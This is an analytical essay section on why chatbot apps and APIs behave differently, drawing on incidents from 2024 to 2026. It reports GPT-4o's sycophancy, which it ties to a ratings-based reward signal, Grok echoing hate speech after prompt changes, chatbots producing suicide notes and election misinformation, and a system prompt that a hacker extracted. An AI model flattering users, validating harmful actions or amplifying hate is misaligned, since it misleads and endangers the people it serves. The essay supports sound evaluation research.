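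Independent checks wouldn't require publishing private chats. An outside auditor could run its own grading instructions on OpenAI's logs inside the company's systems and take away only the totals. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies test open, consented datasets against their private data, as they did with WildChat. Wang, Ho and Koyejo ask companies for anonymised or synthetic user profiles that resemble real ones, and for details of how personalization works. Until companies agree to something like this, outsiders can recruit volunteers with established accounts. It would be useful to extend the 800-account study by asking every question twice from each account, once with memory on and once in a temporary chat.

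## Updates and incidents that changed one setting and not the other

Companies regularly change one hidden layer of a chatbot app and leave the rest alone, which outside researchers can't do. When the result is bad enough, the company sometimes explains what it changed. Researchers can treat such an episode as a rough natural experiment. Its value depends on which layer changed, who reported the change, and whether someone testing through the API would have noticed it.

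### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

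OpenAI mainly blamed training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, instead emphasised the system message. In a post that Willison recorded, he wrote that OpenAI had launched with one that had unintended effects. Willison then compared copies of the prompt from before and after the fix, both extracted by a well-known hacker. The earlier copy told ChatGPT to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, lists both training techniques and system prompts among the things the company would refine.

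The two explanations are compatible, because a model trained to please may respond especially strongly to an instruction to adapt. ChatGPT ran the new weights with a corrected prompt for some hours between the prompt change and the rollback. Comparing those hours with the two days before would show how much the prompt contributed, but OpenAI's account includes no figures.

The result of an API test would have depended on the endpoint. OpenAI describes an update to ChatGPT and names no API endpoint. A dated GPT-4o snapshot should not have changed. The "chatgpt-4o-latest" endpoint, which was meant to track ChatGPT's version, probably received the new weights. Even then, a call sent without a system message would not have included ChatGPT's faulty one.

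Testing in the right setting does not help much if nobody measures the behaviour that has changed. OpenAI had the right weights and the real app, but it still missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in its A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy.

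### Grok in May and July 2025

In May 2025, Grok's account on X repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change on 14 May and bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change was to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February.

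The cause of the July incident was harder to identify. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the line on the day of the incident, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and it seemed to be the obvious cause.

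xAI's own investigation pointed to something else. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some code upstream of the bot, and the update brought back a set of old instructions. xAI says it found the responsible lines through ablations, meaning that it took out parts of the text and watched what changed. One line told the bot not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. With these instructions, the bot tended to echo whatever was in the thread, including hate speech.

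Anyone following xAI's public prompts would have seen the line about political incorrectness but probably not the lines xAI blamed, at least one of which was missing from the repository.

If xAI's account is right, a bare API call would have shown nothing unusual in either month. Even a test of the Grok app might have found nothing, because xAI's statements concern the automated account on X, which is a separate product with its own prompt. The July update was live for 16 hours, so a test run once a week at a random time would have had about a 10% chance of catching it. The tester would also have needed a thread with offensive content for the bot to echo.

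xAI called the July cause "independent of the underlying language model", in the statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). This is a fair description of what changed, but the model still had to turn those three lines into praise for Hitler, and another model might have handled them better. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same lines and the same threads through their APIs.

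### Claude Code in spring 2026

In the closest parallel in 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained from early March that its work was getting worse. Anthropic eventually found three causes, which LeadDev describes in detail.

| In effect | What Anthropic changed | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| from 4 March | lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce delays | reasoning settings |
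| 26 March to 10 April | introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning during a session | conversation history |
| 16 to 20 April | told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls | system prompt |

The changes affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and a toolkit for building agents, but not the API, according to the company's account as reported by The Decoder. A researcher testing Opus 4.6 through the API could have got steady results while people using the same model in Claude Code got worse ones.

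Anthropic admits that at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule, so the overall effect looked like inconsistent decline, and reports of it were hard to tell from ordinary complaints.

During the same weeks, the benchmark audit was testing Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in the Claude chat app. The Decoder does not list the chat app among the affected products, so these faults probably don't explain the audit's results. But the audit could not have distinguished a similar change in the chat app from a gap between the app and the API.

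### How much an incident can prove

These cases are strong evidence that the layers around a model can matter a great deal. According to xAI, a few lines of text made Grok unusable within hours, without any change to the model. Incidents in which a company changes only the prompt also avoid a weakness of the side-by-side audits, because the checkpoint stays the same and nobody has to guess whether two sets of weights match.

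Publicised incidents are poor evidence of how often one setting changes without the other, or of what share of those changes affect behaviour. The public hears about changes that go badly wrong, but rarely about a prompt edit that has no effect or makes replies slightly worse. OpenAI says it did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Outsiders also have to take the diagnosis largely on trust, because nobody outside the companies could repeat the ablations on the live systems. xAI had a commercial reason to blame the instructions instead of a model that it sells to developers, and Anthropic had one to say that its API was not involved. These motives don't make either account false, and OpenAI blamed its own training, which was presumably less comfortable.

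Researchers could get a better estimate by asking the same few dozen questions through both the API and the app every day for several months. This would be especially informative for Claude, because Anthropic dates its published prompts and researchers could check whether the answers changed when the prompts did. Most edits might have no measurable effect.

### A GPT-5 endpoint that reversed

An API can also change while its name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* that the same OpenAI service could behave quite differently within months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* contains a more dramatic example from repeating its test of simulated users who drift into delusion.

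SpiralBench's original run took place in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched. Kirgis and colleagues compared its results on 14 opening messages with their own API runs on the same messages from early October. Both sets of runs used the "gpt-5-chat-latest" endpoint. In August it showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October the ratio was roughly as large but reversed.

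A change in the grader probably doesn't explain the reversal. The researchers graded the replies with a dated snapshot of GPT-5, which should not have changed. GPT-4o's API results were also about the same in both months, and a change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected those too. With 14 conversations per run the ratios are imprecise, but chance is very unlikely to explain a shift from 10:1 to 1:10.

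GPT-4o is an imperfect control because it went along with the simulated user under almost any conditions. GPT-5 may have been closer to the point where one cautious reply changes the course of the conversation. One research assistant noticed such a shift in the October API transcripts, from reinforcing delusions to recommending help. A small difference in set-up between the August and October runs could then have had a large effect on GPT-5 and almost none on GPT-4o.

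The choice of grader affects the size of the reversal. The research assistants who graded the October conversations scored positive behaviour 2.6 times as high as negative, while GPT-5's grades put the ratio at roughly ten. The research assistants did not grade the August run. The change of direction is well supported, but "ten times" is a rough figure from one automated grader.

The most likely cause is a model update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on 3 October the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, which reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The chat endpoint was meant to follow ChatGPT, so if the API tests ran after that date, they may have reached the updated model.

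The reduction alone would be too small to explain a full reversal. If the August scores were 10 for negative behaviour and 1 for positive, an 80% cut would leave 2 to 1. Positive behaviour would have to rise from 1 to 20 to make the ratio 1 to 10. OpenAI measured something different, so its percentage doesn't transfer directly, but either positive behaviour also rose steeply or earlier updates contributed. A steep rise is plausible for an update meant to guide people towards real-world support.

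Kirgis and colleagues would have been badly misled if they had compared their October app conversations with the August API results, because most of the very large gap between the app and the API would have come from the difference in dates.

### The 2024 election test

Companies have also used the difference between the API and the app to dispute unwelcome findings. The best-documented dispute began in January 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, tested five models on 26 questions voters might ask. More than 40 election officials and AI experts took part. A majority of raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). GPT-4, for example, answered that Texans may wear a MAGA hat to vote, which state law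 forbids.

All the answers in the study came through APIs. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, said this made the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, while the public would use Meta AI. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reported Google's objection that the test had reached Gemini through a third-party service, not the consumer app. Anthropic said that its planned election pop-up would not appear in the API.

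The companies had a good argument, because they had promised election safeguards for their own chatbots, such as links to official information and refusals to answer, and a test that bypasses these can't show what a voter using the chatbot would read. Press coverage made the problem worse. The CBS News headline *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* presents the findings as being about chatbots, although AP cautioned in *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) that API queries don't exactly represent how people use chatbots.

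Proof News reasonably replied that other companies build products on these APIs, so voters may use the models there without knowing it. Perplexity Labs and Poe, for instance, offered Llama 2 in web chatbots. Meta's guide to responsible use of Llama 2 did not mention elections and left developers to assess the risks themselves. On this view, Meta supplied the bare model as a product, and its errors were worth measuring however Meta AI answered.

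Proof News then put six of the questions to the consumer chatbots. Its *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports mixed results. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. Neither gave false information, so Meta and Google were right about what their own users saw. Meanwhile, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* found in mid-March that the five original models were still often inaccurate.

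OpenAI and Anthropic did less well. Despite the companies' promises, ChatGPT never sent users to CanIVote.org and Claude never sent them to TurboVote.org. Anthropic said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed its election prompt. Anyone who assumed the app was safer because the company had announced a safeguard would have been wrong during those weeks.

Both chatbots gave some better answers than the API had in January, including on the MAGA hat. This is weak evidence that the app improved the answers, because the models were different too. The API test used GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to data released by the AI Democracy Projects, while the chatbots ran GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The companies had also seen the questions in advance.

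Calling the January test "meaningless" was too strong, because it was a reasonable measure of what developers got from these models, though a poor measure of Meta AI and Gemini. It took only 24 answers from the apps to decide between the two readings.

### Later disputes

OpenAI made a similar objection in October 2025 to a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH found harmful content in 63 of 120 responses from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI said the study had used the API and did not reflect its early October update, automatic routing to safer models or parental controls. Given the reversal on the GPT-5 chat endpoint, the timing objection deserves at least as much weight as the API objection. If the responses are treated as independent, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

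CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes ChatGPT-5 producing fictional suicide notes and very low-calorie diet instructions for a 13-year-old user, apparently in the consumer app. This shows that the app's extra protections could fail, but not how often, so it doesn't answer OpenAI's objection to the 53% figure.

Some researchers now acknowledge the problem before a company points it out. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on election questions in June 2026. They tested five through an API with web search switched on, and list as a limitation that voters might see different answers in the apps. Meta offered no comparable API, so analysts typed the questions into Meta AI by hand. Its model, Muse Spark, had the lowest share of accurate and complete answers in English,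 at 61%, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5. Some of that difference could come from the different access method, and the researchers warn against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

Their comparison of languages is more reliable because each model answered in both languages by the same route. The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, and all six models did worse in Spanish, including the one tested in its app. A difference between routes could distort this result only if the app's extra layers helped one language more than the other.

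A dispute like the one in 2024 arose just before the November 2026 midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots in October and found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic told NPR (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026) that some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had done part of the work through the API. Unlike in 2024, the testers replied that they had checked for this difference, and IFPG said a separate internal study had found Claude's API and web responses comparable.

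That is the right check, but NPR gives no figures, questions or dates for it, and Claude's app was changing at the time. On 14 October, Anthropic announced that Claude would start answering US users' voting questions with official state information later that month (Financial Express, *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results*, 2026). A comparison from the first week of October could have been out of date by the end of the month.

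Both sides could be right about the same answers. On Claude.ai, Anthropic displays a banner that points people to TurboVote when they ask about registration or polling places. The banner sits outside the model's reply, so a comparison of the text alone would miss it. A voter could read the same wrong registration deadline in the app that the API gives, but next to a link to the correct one. We can't tell from API output or app transcripts whether enough voters would click the link.
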